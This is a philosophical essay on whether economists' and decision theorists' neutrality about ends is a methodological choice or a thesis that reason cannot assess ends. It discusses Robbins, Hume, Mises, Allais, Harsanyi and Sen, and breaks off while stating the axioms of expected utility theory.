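# Is neutrality about ends in economics and decision theory a modelling choice or a claim about reason?

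## What it means to take ends as given

Researchers in economics and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes may be uncertain) take ends as given when they ask how well a person's choices serve what the person wants, and they mostly say nothing about whether it is worth wanting. A financial adviser does the same when a client says she wants to stop work at fifty-five and spend the rest of her life sailing. The adviser works out what she must save each month, warns her that her pension starts later than she thought, and asks how she would cope with a bad decade on the stock market. The adviser doesn't ask whether thirty years on a boat is a good way to spend a life.

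Sailing is the client's end, or final goal, because she wants it for its own sake. The savings plan is a means, which she takes up because she expects it to help her achieve that end. Philosophers use "means" broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a means may cause an end, form part of it (as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata), meet a precondition for it or stop something that would prevent it, and it may offer only a chance of success. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option or outcome against another. The client has one if she would rather have a small safe pension than a larger risky one. Many preferences depend on beliefs about means, so she may stop preferring a certain fund once the adviser shows her its fees.

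Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to one's ends, whether those ends are good or bad. In Immanuel Kant's example, a doctor who will not take the steps needed to cure a patient has the same fault as a poisoner who will not take the steps needed to kill a victim.

An adviser can take an end as given and still help to find out what it is. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, imagines someone who longs for the respect of an estranged brother. A psychosurgeon offers to operate on the brother to produce the respect directly. We would naturally answer that nobody wants respect that way. Hubin explains that the person never wanted just any situation in which the brother feels respect, only the usual kind, in which the respect is earned. An adviser who helps the person see this makes the end more exact without judging it.

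### Four claims behind one phrase

If asked why they didn't discuss the sailing, the adviser might say that doing so is not an adviser's job, that the calculation needs a target but works with any, that no figures could settle the matter, or that there is nothing to settle because no way of spending a life is reasonable or unreasonable in itself. People use the phrase "ends are given" for all four claims, though they are very different.

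Taking ends as given can mean leaving them outside a field's scope. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) called economics "entirely neutral between ends" just after defining it as the study of how people use scarce means. The neutrality follows from that definition, and other fields can still study ends.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) hold tastes fixed as a modelling choice. Their reason is that an economist who may explain a change in behaviour by saying "tastes changed" can stop there, while one who may not has to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes. For example, people who hear good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker assume that the taste for music stays the same but that listening builds skill, so each later hour yields more appreciation and the effective price of appreciation falls. They treat heroin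 the same way, except that past use raises the effective price of later euphoria. Neither account depends on whether music is worth loving or euphoria worth having. They consider the assumption of fixed tastes justified if it explains more than the assumption that tastes change.

Both answers are forms of methodological neutrality, which means not assessing ends because doing so falls outside a field's scope or a model's purpose, without claiming that anyone could or couldn't assess them.

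"No figures could settle it" is a claim about evidence. A survey can establish how many retired sailors are content, but it cannot verify that a life of sailing is worth wanting. One can grant this and still think that people reason well or badly about the question. No experiment verifies that believing a contradiction is a mistake, yet hardly anyone concludes that contradictions are beyond criticism. The conclusion that reason cannot assess ends requires an extra premise, that reason cannot assess whatever science cannot verify. That premise is much more contentious than the observation that science cannot verify which ends are worth wanting. Mongin (2018) finds a comparable gap in Robbins, and dismisses two supporting arguments, from value neutrality and from the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is", as essentially unrelated to the very strong conclusion Robbins wanted.

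The remaining answer is that there is nothing to settle. In the preface to *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Bertrand Russell (1954) wrote that reason is the choice of the right means to an end one wishes to achieve, and "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". In a book that Boris Smus quotes in a review, the economist Herbert Simon likewise wrote that reason is "wholly instrumental" and "cannot tell us where to go". Both were stating the thesis about reason, that no end is rational or irrational in itself. This thesis applies to everyone, including philosophers, so if it is true, nobody could have done the job that the adviser left undone.

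Because of the words "in itself", someone who accepts the thesis can still object to an end that rests on a mistake (the client has never been to sea and assumes that she does not get seasick) or to a set of ends that cannot all fit into one life. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what the thesis excludes. A madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press it, his attitudes cohere perfectly. Philosophers who trace reasons to an agent's desires have to say that he ought to press it. Others hold that reasons depend on what is valuable whether or not anyone desires it, and they find fault with the end itself.

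The example also shows that "rational" has two meanings. It can mean that a person's attitudes fit together, or that the person wants and does what there is reason to want and do. In the first sense, the thesis about reason is almost trivial, because it usually takes at least two attitudes to clash, so almost any single end counts as rational. A critic of the madman would want to deny the thesis only in the second sense.

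If the thesis is true, it strongly justifies economists' neutrality about ends. But their neutrality doesn't support the thesis to a comparable degree, because the field's boundaries and the model's purposes would make just as much sense if some ends were irrational.

### Hume, and the difference between reasons and motives

Russell relied on a sentence by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in Book II of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40): "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The sentence concludes an argument about what moves people. A merchant adds up his accounts, Hume observes, because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. The prospect of pleasure or pain supplies the impulse, and reasoning directs it by tracing causes and effects. Someone indifferent to both the causes and the effects would have no interest in tracing them. Hume infers that reason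 by itself can't stop an action, since it never starts one and only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse.

Hume then gives a different argument, that a passion cannot in itself be contrary to reason. A passion is an "original existence". It no more represents anything than being thirsty or over five feet tall does, so it cannot misrepresent the world. It counts as unreasonable only in a derivative sense, when it rests on belief in something that does not exist or when a person acting on it misjudges cause and effect and chooses means that will not work. Without either mistake, Hume finds nothing unreasonable even in a person who would "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

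This second argument is the classic source of the thesis about reason. It depends heavily on the premise that reason concerns only truth and falsehood. Anyone who thinks that considerations can count for or against wanting something, as evidence counts for or against believing something, will reject that premise.

The argument about the merchant also gave rise to the Humean theory of motivation, the psychological claim that belief alone never moves an agent to act and that action always requires some desire. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, uses the example of someone standing on another person's foot to distinguish this theory from claims about what people ought to do. There is a reason for the offender to get off, whatever the offender wants to do. There is also a reason why the offender stays, which is a desire to hurt the other person and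 a belief that this hurts. The Humean theory of motivation is about the second kind of reason, which explains action. One can therefore accept the theory and still think there is reason not to want to cause pain for its own sake. One can also reject it, because one thinks the belief "I promised" can by itself get a person out of bed, without thinking that reason favours any end over another.

Russell conflated a claim about reason with a claim about what causes action. A few lines after denying that reason chooses ends, he added that desires are "the only possible causes of action". That could be true even if some desires were unreasonable.

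*The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* distinguishes a description of action from a standard for judging it. The Humean theory of action is that agents do what maximises the expected satisfaction of their desires, and the Humean theory of rationality is that it is rational for them to do so. Christine Korsgaard has objected that together the two theories make irrational action impossible, since everyone would always be doing the rational thing. The paper replies by measuring desire by its immediate pull when explaining action and by its settled strength when judging whether the action is rational. Both the objection and the reply depend on the two theories being distinct.

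One argument goes from a theory of motivation to a claim about reasons. If only desires can move people, and a consideration must be able to move a person to be a reason for that person, then reasons depend on desires. Bernard Williams argued roughly this. Korsgaard replies, according to Paul Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, that a reason must be able to move people only in so far as they are rational, so a consideration that does not move someone may still be a reason for that person. Paul Russell thinks this reply avoids the problem, because it does not explain how reason without desire gets anybody to act. He may well be right that Kantians need to explain this. But the argument still depends on the premise that a reason must be able to move the person, and a theory of motivation does not include that premise.

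Scholars also dispute whether Hume held the view now called Humean. His remark about the scratched finger suggests that he thought reason judges means and leaves ends alone. Yet he adds that when a person picks hopeless means, strictly only the false judgement is unreasonable, and that preferring one's own acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hampton, Millgram and Korsgaard among those who therefore read him as a sceptic about all practical reason, including instrumental reason, and Setiya among those who object. John Broome gives the example of a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, so on Hume's account there is nothing to criticise, though this seems a clear failure of instrumental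 rationality. Hubin calls the modern theories descendants of Hume's but doubts that Hume had a theory of practical rationality at all. *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* (2009) argues similarly that Hume fits neither side of the modern debate about motivation, because he did not share its assumption that the topic is the reasons people act for. Economists who cite Hume for the idea that rationality is efficiency may be misreading him, if he did not consider even inefficiency a failure of reason.

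### The inference from practice to reason

Another route to the thesis about reason starts from what economists do. It runs as follows.

1. Economists assess people's choices without assessing their ends.
2. The formal theory of choice limits ends only by consistency.
3. That theory is the whole of practical reason.
4. So no end is irrational in itself.
5. So greater intelligence gives an agent no reason to change its ends.

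Step 2 refers to utility theory, which represents an agent's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes, provided that the preferences fit together in certain ways. For example, someone who prefers sailing to golf and golf to gardening must prefer sailing to gardening. Step 3 is the exhaustiveness premise, which is that instrumental and consistency requirements are the only requirements of practical reason. Step 5 is similar to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is.

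Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 alone, so the inference does not need step 1. What economists do may help to explain why the exhaustiveness premise seems natural, since a theory that achieves so much without judging ends can easily look complete, but it is weak evidence that the premise is true. Hubin, who defends a Humean view, suspects that the view's popularity in the social sciences does not come from a serious appraisal of it as philosophy.

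Hubin also splits that view into two parts. The first is that reasons pass from ends to means, so whoever has a reason for the end has a reason for the means. Hubin thinks this is nearly indisputable and that Kant accepted it too. The second, which is where the main dispute lies, is that the ultimate source of reasons is what the agent happens to desire. Taking ends as given, as a financial adviser does, requires only the first part. Formal theorists may be in the same position. Hubin reports Stephen Darwall's argument that their results hold equally well whether the ranking of outcomes comes from an agent's desires or from something else, such as how worthy of preference the outcomes are. If Darwall is right, one can accept every theorem and still reject step 3.

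Step 5 also adds something new, since it concerns what a more intelligent agent would have reason to do with the ends it already has. Even Hume accepts that knowledge can change what we want. He says he may long for a fruit he believes is delicious, but the longing stops once someone convinces him he is mistaken. So step 5 is plausible at most for ends that don't rest on a mistake, and an agent intelligent enough to find all its mistakes might have to give up some ends it now considers final.

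To tell which claim an author is making, it helps to ask what reason the author gives for leaving ends unassessed, and what in the work would have to change if ends turned out to be open to rational assessment. Stigler and Becker justify their assumption by what it explains, and almost nothing in their work would have to change. Their account of music would still hold if someone proved that loving music is rational and loving heroin is not. Bertrand Russell appeals to the meaning of "reason", and such a proof would make his statement false.

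Some positions combine a choice of method with a claim about people. Stigler and Becker describe, but do not adopt, an older view of tastes on which one may criticise a man for satisfying his desires inefficiently, but the desires themselves are data. On the same view, force can restrain an adult's taste for arson, but persuasion cannot change it. This is a claim about whether argument can change what people want, and the success of treating desires as data, which is a choice of method, is no evidence for it.

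## Why economists leave ends unassessed

Step 1 of the inference is broadly true, but economists give quite different reasons for not assessing ends, and few of those reasons concern whether reason can assess them.

The most influential defence of leaving ends unassessed is Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932, revised 1935). British economists had usually defined their subject as the study of material welfare, and the writer Thomas Carlyle had derided it as a "pig-philosophy". In reply, Robbins imagines a community that lives for sensual pleasure until a preacher converts it to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. An economist can explain the community in the same terms before and after the conversion, because time is scarce whether people divide it between orgies and sleep or between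 prayer and good works.

The explanation works whether or not the converts had good reason to change, so it is a clear case of methodological neutrality. The attitude is older than the book. Robbins quotes David Ricardo, who agreed with the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say that an economist may tell you how to become rich but should not advise you to prefer riches to indolence.

### Robbins's arguments for neutrality

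Two of Robbins's contemporaries, Ralph Hawtrey and J. A. Hobson, wanted economists to say which values are valid. Robbins gives several reasons for refusing in his final chapter.

Robbins takes one reason for leaving ends unassessed from the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that social scientists can and should study people's values without endorsing or rejecting them. Weber called this value-freedom. People's values help cause their actions, so a social scientist has to know what those values are, but whether they are correct makes no difference to the explanation. To explain the price of pork in a town where some people think eating it is sinful, an economist needs to know how many people believe this and how strictly they keep to the rule, but not whether they are right. Robbins says that whether people's valuations are "valuable valuations" is outside the scope of economic analysis.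 He sets the question aside here without denying that it has an answer.

Another reason for leaving ends unassessed is the gap between "is" and "ought". In Book III of the *Treatise*, Hume complained that writers on morals slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second kind could follow from the first. Philosophers have since turned this complaint into the principle that no "ought" statement follows from "is" statements alone. Robbins illustrates the gap with pork. Economists can check whether the price of pork varies with supply and demand by asking people how much they would buy at various prices, or by giving them money and watching them at the market. Neither method can test the claim that it is wrong to value pork, although that claim has greatly influenced how whole peoples live. Robbins concludes that there is a "logical gulf"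 between studying what is and studying what ought to be.

The pork example shows that asking people questions and watching what they do will not establish that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that nothing else could. The economist R. W. Souter objected in 1933 that formal logic sets out how people ought to reason and yet is a science. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* recounts this and many other objections from the 1930s, when Robbins's book had a largely hostile reception in academic journals. Souter's point is difficult for anyone who thinks reasoned inquiry cannot assess any "ought" statement, since economists themselves rely on standards of good reasoning.

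The remaining reason for leaving ends unassessed is practical. Robbins argues that analysis can often settle disagreements about means, whereas a disagreement about ends is a case of "thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live, depending on how much the difference matters and how strong the opponents are. He imagines a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation, with Hawtrey as secretary. They would be unlikely to produce an agreed document on the ethics of usury, but on the effects of state regulation of the discount rate they ought to manage unanimity, or at least a majority report "with Lenin perhaps dissenting". Since avoidable disagreement is so common, he thinks it worth separating out the questions on which people can hope to agree.

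This is a sensible reason for dividing up the work. If two ministers disagree about a tariff, it helps to know whether they disagree about whether it will create jobs or whether one of them cares more about farmers. The economist can help only with the first disagreement. Separating the two is useful even without a theory of reason.

### From a limit on economics to "no room for argument"

Robbins also makes much stronger claims. He writes that economics "cannot pronounce on the validity of ultimate judgments of value", which limits only one field. A few pages later he extends the limit to every science, writing that "neither Economics nor any other science can provide any solvent" for differences about ends. He also writes that "there is no room for argument" between people who disagree about the morality of taking interest and understand what they are talking about.

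Moral philosophers argue about usury without claiming to do science, so this last statement dismisses their work too. It follows from the statement about science only if all reasoned argument is scientific, and Robbins doesn't argue for that. The committee example doesn't support it either. Four people with very different outlooks would probably disagree about usury, but people also disagree about questions that have better and worse answers. In the same example, Robbins thinks Lenin might also disagree about the discount rate, but he doesn't conclude that its effects are beyond argument.

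Robbins comes closest to stating the exhaustiveness premise when he defines rationality in choice as "nothing more and nothing less than choice with complete awareness of the alternatives rejected". By this definition, a voter who wants equal incomes above everything else is rational if she knows what she would give up for equality. So is a tyrant who wants to destroy a city and knows what he is destroying. Robbins gives no argument for "nothing more". His definition is in one respect stricter than the formal theory of choice, which requires only consistent preferences, because a person can meet that requirement without knowing what she is giving up. Consistency plays a smaller part in his account. He treats perfect consistency as a simplifying assumption, like perfect foresight, and points out that economists can explain what happens when people want cheap goods and also vote for tariffs.

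Other passages fit badly with "no room for argument". Economics, he says, helps people to choose ends that are consistent with one another. For example, when conditions in various countries change at different rates, a government cannot have both stable prices and stable exchange rates, and few people would notice this without economic theory. In a footnote he explains that he means consistency of achievement, not consistency of ends. Arranging to be with two masters at the same time in different places is objectively inconsistent. Someone may also think it ethically inconsistent to serve two masters at all, but an economist can expose only the first kind of inconsistency. If two ends can also clash "on the plane of valuation", as he allows, then people still have something to discuss about ends after they know which ones are feasible together.

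Robbins also wanted economists to think about ethics. He explains that separating economics from ethics doesn't stop economists from taking a view on ethical questions, just as separating botany from aesthetics doesn't stop botanists from having opinions about the layout of gardens. He greatly hoped that economists would have "speculated long and widely" on such matters, because otherwise they would not appreciate what people were asking them. His own views appear in his discussion of minimum wages. He says an economist cannot call the policy uneconomical if a society knowingly accepts some unemployment in return for it. But he adds that "as private individuals" we may think such a society sacrifices real happiness for the "false end" of reducing inequality, and may suspect its members of lacking imagination. It is hard to see what could make an end false if no end is better supported than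 any other. Accusing people of lacking imagination also sounds like criticism of how they arrived at their ends, though perhaps he was only expressing distaste.

At the end of the book, Robbins admits that economics depends for its significance, though not for its existence, on "an ultimate valuation" that it is desirable to be rational and to choose with knowledge. Someone who prefers to surrender to blind impulse has no use for economics. Robbins writes that with such people "there can be no argument", but he then seems to offer one when he says that a revolt against reason is a revolt against life itself.

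The admission barely weakens economists' neutrality. A theory of navigation is useful only to people who want to arrive somewhere, but it can still be neutral between ports. The admission does mean that he cannot present rational choice as what remains once all values are removed, because he values it himself, expects his readers to value it too, and is appalled by those who don't.

### Mongin's criticism and a defence of Robbins

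Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, explains why neither Weber's advice nor Hume's principle can keep values out of economics. He points out that Weber's advice concerns ends and means, whereas economists reason about preferences and constraints. In an example he takes from the book itself, Robinson Crusoe wants wood for fires and for a fence but doesn't have enough for both. In terms of ends and means, one can say only that Crusoe has two ends and one scarce means, which doesn't tell him how to divide the wood. To solve his problem, an economist has to know how Crusoe ranks combinations, such as a long fence with few fires against a short fence with many, and which combinations his wood allows. Each combination mixes partly achieved ends with partly used-up means. A government compares the same kind of combinations when it weighs low unemployment and a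 large deficit against moderate levels of both. So even if an economist can treat an end as given without making a value judgement, whether the same holds for a preference ranking is a separate question.

Mongin thinks that neutrality about ends does not hold when an economist gives advice. A client usually has a few stated aims but not a complete ranking. To construct the ranking, the economist must add principles such as transitivity, and each addition is arguably a value judgement. One can defend transitivity by pointing out that a person with intransitive preferences could lose money through a series of trades, but this defence assumes that the person wants to keep the money.

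This criticism is somewhat unfair to Robbins, who says repeatedly that economists take ends as given "in scales of relative valuation", and who explains consistency as preferring A to C if one prefers A to B and B to C. That is already close to the modern language of preferences. The criticism is stronger against the picture of an adviser who merely receives ends from a client and works out the means. The client may form many of those ends only as the adviser asks questions, and the adviser's idea of a sensible answer will affect the result.

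Another shortcoming of Hume's principle is that it restricts inference in only one direction. It rules out deriving an "ought" from premises that contain only "is", but it allows both in the same theory. An economist who starts with no value judgements will end with none. But an economist could just as consistently start with the postulate that governments should maintain full employment, add facts about labour markets, and derive both recommendations and further facts. Mongin notes that factual conclusions often follow from premises about what ought to be. On one common understanding, for example, if a government ought to do something, then it can do it. Words like "poverty" also describe and evaluate at once, so from the statement that a family is poor, together with its circumstances, one can predict a good deal about what it will buy.

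He borrows a comic example from the philosopher Charles Pigden. Apart from trivial exceptions, no conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that do not mention hedgehogs, but it would be odd to infer that zoologists should keep hedgehogs out of zoology. The logical point about "ought" is of the same kind, so economists need some further reason to keep values out of economics.

Mongin asks what reason would be strong enough, and finds only the claim that people cannot investigate values rationally because values are a matter of feeling. Philosophers call this view of values emotivism. A. J. Ayer gave its classic statement in 1936, four years after the first edition of Robbins's book. It holds that a person who calls usury wrong expresses an attitude and says nothing true or false. Mongin reports that philosophers now generally reject emotivism, and he thinks even those who still accept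 it would probably agree that people can discuss values rationally.

If he is right about the missing step, the claim that reason cannot assess ends would be a premise of the strongest argument for excluding values from economics. It would then be circular to cite the practice of excluding values as evidence for that claim. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, describes the idea that value judgements are subjective as a piece of philosophy that many people have gradually come to accept as if it were common sense. An economist of the 1930s could easily have taken that idea for granted and seen no need to state the step.

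The best defence of Robbins is that he never wanted the strong conclusion. Colander, in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, argues that Robbins meant to keep value judgements out of "economic science", a small, mostly theoretical branch of economists' work. Robbins wanted a second branch, under the old name of political economy, in which economists would combine theory with values to discuss policy. In 1937 he described one of his own books as an essay in political economy, and in a 1981 lecture he insisted that this was "not (repeat not)" a recent habit. Colander also quotes a 1927 review in which Robbins calls anyone who claims much exactitude for economics a quack, and says he wants to exclude ethics so that economists investigate only a subject on which positive statements are at least conceivable.

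Scarantino reads Robbins in much the same way. On this reading, economists' values may properly influence which problems they study and what they do with the results, but not whether they accept a hypothesis. Many early critics knew that Robbins did not forbid economists to give advice. Roy Harrod complained in 1938 that the economist as adviser would still be "completely stultified", because the advice would no longer carry the authority of science. This dispute was about the standing of economists, and both sides could have agreed that people reason well or badly about ends.

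Scarantino leaves the dispute open, partly because evidence rarely proves an economic hypothesis. Suppose an economist has to decide whether to accept the hypothesis that equally qualified men and women receive different wages for similar work. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to accept the hypothesis if false, compared with rejecting it if true. How bad each mistake would be seems to be a moral question, and it arises within the science itself.

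This defence answers the charge that Robbins wanted to silence economists on questions of value, but it doesn't justify his claim that there is "no room for argument" about them. If there were no room, his political economists could only announce their preferences, and at times he seems to have thought that. Scarantino notes that in the same 1927 review Robbins wrote that economists need not deny themselves "the liberty of dogmatizing". Most likely, he held a well-argued view about the scope of economic science and a sceptical view about values that he hardly argued for. Economists who cite him on the scope of their science don't need to share his scepticism about values.

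### Prediction, observation and respect

Other economists have left ends alone for reasons that do not appear in Robbins, or that he rejected.

Milton Friedman held in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that a theory should be tested by its predictions, and that the realism of its assumptions matters little. A theory that treats an expert billiard player as calculating all the angles may predict his shots very well, even though he makes no such calculations. An economist who follows Friedman attributes preferences to people because doing so helps to predict what they will buy. Whether people should have those preferences is irrelevant to that purpose, as it was to Stigler and Becker's account of music and heroin. In the same essay Friedman remarked that people can ultimately only fight over differences in basic values, which is close to "thy blood or mine", but his account of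 how to test a theory does not depend on that remark.

Some economists go further and use "rational" to mean only that some theory can predict a person's choices. Sugden (1991) describes economists who say that rationality has no real content beyond consistency, and who turn out to mean only this. A man who reliably sets fire to barns would be rational in this sense. Calling him rational would not defend what he does, because these economists no longer use the word to assess people. Their use of it therefore has no bearing on the thesis about reason.

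Prediction cannot have been everyone's reason, because some of the founders of modern decision theory did not think their theory predicted well. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, reviewed the proceedings of a 1952 Paris conference on risk attended by many of the leading figures, and found that only Friedman made a sustained attempt to defend expected utility theory as a description of behaviour. Paul Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for explaining what real people do and defended it as an account of how a rational person should choose. People who recommend a theory on those grounds can't say they ignore ends because they are only making predictions. They need some other reason, such as the view that rational choice means only consistent choice, which Mongin describes as the usual view in economics. An economist who holds this view will call a person irrational for making choices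 that no utility function could represent, but not for having one utility function rather than another, such as one that makes her very cautious with money.

Economists also leave ends unassessed because they work from observed choices. In 1938 Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what people choose, without reference to what goes on in their minds. This became known as the revealed preference approach. Suppose two men buy identical boats, one because he loves the sea and the other to get away from his family. If choices are the only data, an economist records the same preference for both and has no information about their ends to assess. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2008) defend this approach against colleagues who want to bring in psychology and brain science. They write that standard economics has no therapeutic ambition, meaning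 that it does not try to improve people's objectives and takes no position on whether someone should pursue happiness, do her duty or follow an impulse. They present this as a description of the economist's job, which leaves a therapist or a friend free to assess a person's ends.

Robbins did not share this reason. He thought economists had to refer to people's expectations to explain even ordinary prices, and that nobody can observe an expectation from outside. He was willing to settle a question about a man's preferences by asking him.

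Economists also leave ends unassessed out of respect for people's own judgement, or consumer sovereignty, a term the economist William Hutt popularised in the 1930s. Roughly, it means that producers and governments should serve the wants people have rather than decide for them what to want. Someone might hold this view because they think that people usually know their own lives best, or that adults have a right to run their own lives even when they run them badly. Neither reason implies that ends are beyond criticism. The second makes most sense if some ends are open to criticism, because a right to choose badly matters little if no choice of ends can be bad. John Stuart Mill, for example, believed both that some pleasures are better than others and that the state should leave adults free to choose the worse ones.

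Consumer sovereignty is itself a value, as Robbins saw. He argued that showing that an arrangement gives people the greatest possible freedom of choice does not show that it is desirable, since people may reasonably care more about other things. This was a difficulty for economists who wanted to give scientific advice on policy. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that was supposed to meet Robbins's standards. An economist could recommend a policy if the people who gained could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. This seemed to avoid any judgement about whose satisfaction mattered more. But in 1950, according to Scarantino, Ian Little pointed out that anyone who recommends a policy because it passes the test is assuming that such a potential gain is worth pursuing. Economists can explain people's behaviour without taking a position on any end, but they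 cannot tell a government what to do without taking one unless the government first tells them what it wants.

### Mises and Allais on the rationality of ends

A few economists have said outright that ends are not open to rational assessment. In *Human Action*, Ludwig von Mises (1949) wrote that the terms rational and irrational are "inappropriate and meaningless" when applied to the ultimate ends of action. This is a claim about reason, although how strong a claim it is depends on what Mises meant by "rational".

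Mises held that all human action is rational. Even a person who chooses hopeless means, and so acts contrary to his own purpose, acts rationally in Mises's sense because he has deliberated. For Mises, the opposite of rational action is a reflex. Robbins, commenting on an earlier book by Mises, explains that Mises used the word to separate purposive conduct from "vegetative" reactions, and that he refused on principle to sort conduct into rational and irrational by ethical standards. If Robbins is right, Mises's claim about ends is partly a matter of vocabulary. Calling an action rational in this sense does not assess it, since the word applies equally to a competent doctor, a bungling doctor and a poisoner, so someone who wants to criticise the poisoner's end can use another word.

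Mises did not even require a person's ends to stay the same. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which puts his theory into logical notation, quotes his remark that "Constancy and rationality are entirely different notions". In its version, a person at any given moment ranks all the ends then within reach, with no ties, but no single scale ranks all ends at all times. On this view, someone who values music most in June and money most in July has not made a mistake.

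Mises did have one reason that goes beyond vocabulary. He said that nobody can substitute his own value judgements for those of the person who acts, so it is vain to pass judgement on other people's aims. It is true that my caring about something does not make you care about it. But someone can criticize another person's ends without attempting that substitution. A friend who tells a miser that the money will do him no good if he never spends it is giving the miser a consideration to weigh for himself. Mises would have had to show that no such consideration could ever be a good one, and that does not follow from the impossibility of replacing one person's values with another's.

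The French economist Maurice Allais made a similar claim for a quite different purpose. The 1959 *Review of Maurice Allais, Critique des postulats et axioms de l'école américaine* reports that he defined the rational man as one who pursues coherent ends by appropriate means. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper also attributes to him the view that consistency is the only test of whether ends are rational, and that ends are otherwise arbitrary. She agrees, but objects that by "consistency" he means only that the ends form a certain kind of ordering, which is not what philosophers mean by the word.

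Allais needed a modest definition of rationality because he was arguing against a stronger one. Samuelson and the American statistician Leonard Savage claimed that a rational person's choices under risk must satisfy all the conditions of expected utility theory. Allais replied with the choices now called the Allais paradox, in which a very prudent person gives up a chance at a larger prize for certainty, in a way that violates the theory. As Mongin reconstructs the argument, Allais thought that rationality requires only that people rank their options, use objective probabilities where these exist, and never pick a gamble that is plainly worse than another. These requirements do not imply expected utility theory, so violating the theory does not by itself make someone irrational.

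If some ends were irrational in themselves, Allais's statement about ends would be false, but his case against the Americans would be unaffected. That case requires only that a strong attachment to certainty is not irrational, and one can believe that while thinking that cruelty for its own sake is irrational. Robbins and Friedman also made remarks about ends that their economics did not require.

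### Economists who assess preferences

The tools of economics and decision theory do not require anyone to accept preferences as they are. John Harsanyi, who shared a Nobel prize for work on game theory, used expected utility theory to defend a form of utilitarianism in which the good of a society depends on how far its members get what they prefer. He started from something like consumer sovereignty, the idea that what is good for a person ultimately depends on her own preferences. But in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he counted only a person's true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He also excluded all antisocial preferences, naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

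Hume could have accepted the first qualification, because it corrects preferences that rest on mistakes. The exclusion of antisocial preferences goes further, since a sadist may be well informed and calm. Harsanyi's reason for it is moral. He argued that utilitarians care about people's preferences out of goodwill towards everybody, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another for fun. He did not say that the sadist is irrational, so someone who holds the thesis about reason could accept the whole scheme. But Harsanyi excluded some preferences and still used utility functions, so an economist who uses them does not have to give every preference the same standing.

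Amartya Sen went further and rejected the thesis. In *Rational Fools* (1977) he complained that economists give each person a single ranking and expect it to represent what she wants, what is good for her and what she will do. He suggested that people can also rank whole rankings. A smoker might rank the preferences she would like to have above her actual ones, and the preferences she thinks morally best above both. She would then be using the economist's usual device, a ranking, to assess her own preferences. Sen also argued that people who have lived with severe deprivation often learn to want very little, so a landless labourer may say he is content with a life that gives him almost nothing. An economist who takes the labourer's preferences as given will conclude that he is doing well.

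Sen's work on social choice also bears on Robbins's claim that there is no arguing about ends. Robbins had denied that anyone can compare different people's satisfactions scientifically. If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one, he wrote, we could mock him or lose our tempers, but we could not show that he was wrong. Sen and his followers asked what follows from each way of making such comparisons. They showed that utilitarians, who add up gains and losses, need to compare how much different people gain or lose, while followers of John Rawls, who give priority to the worst off, need to compare how well off different people are. An economist who finds one of these comparisons more defensible therefore has a reason to favour the principle of justice that relies on it. Mongin cites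 this work as something economists would have lost by obeying the ban on values. In it, economists use their usual concept of a utility function to reason about what a society should aim at, though they do not settle which principle is right.

In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), Sen described rationality as subjecting one's choices of actions, objectives and values to reasoned scrutiny. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) accordingly lists him with Kant and the philosopher Derek Parfit among those who think that rationality requires people to select valid ends. The same paper calls this conception of rationality contested and indeterminate, because even the people who accept it agree very little about which ends it requires. This did not much trouble Sen, who thought that scrutiny could rule out some objectives without completely ranking the rest, and by that standard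 people can usefully assess ends even if they never fully agree on them.

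## How utility theory works without assessing ends

Harsanyi and Sen could criticise people's preferences and still use utility functions because utility theory starts from a ranking of options and assigns numbers that describe it, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether the ranking is good. Step 2 of the inference, that the formal theory limits ends only by consistency, is therefore at least roughly true, but it gives very little support to the thesis about reason.

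The standard version of the theory comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in a 1944 book about games. They considered a person who ranks lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A treatment that works nine times in ten is a lottery, and so is a certain outcome, which is a lottery with only one outcome. In the usual notation, A ≼ B means the person likes B at least as much as A, and A ~ B means the person likes them equally. The lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise C is written {pA, (1 − p)C}. The theory has four axioms.

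- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then there is a probability p for which {pA, (1 − p)C} ~ B. Some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as attractive as the one in between.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1 − p)C} ≼ {pB, (1 − p)C}. Adding the same chance of the same third thing to both sides of a comparison does not change the result.

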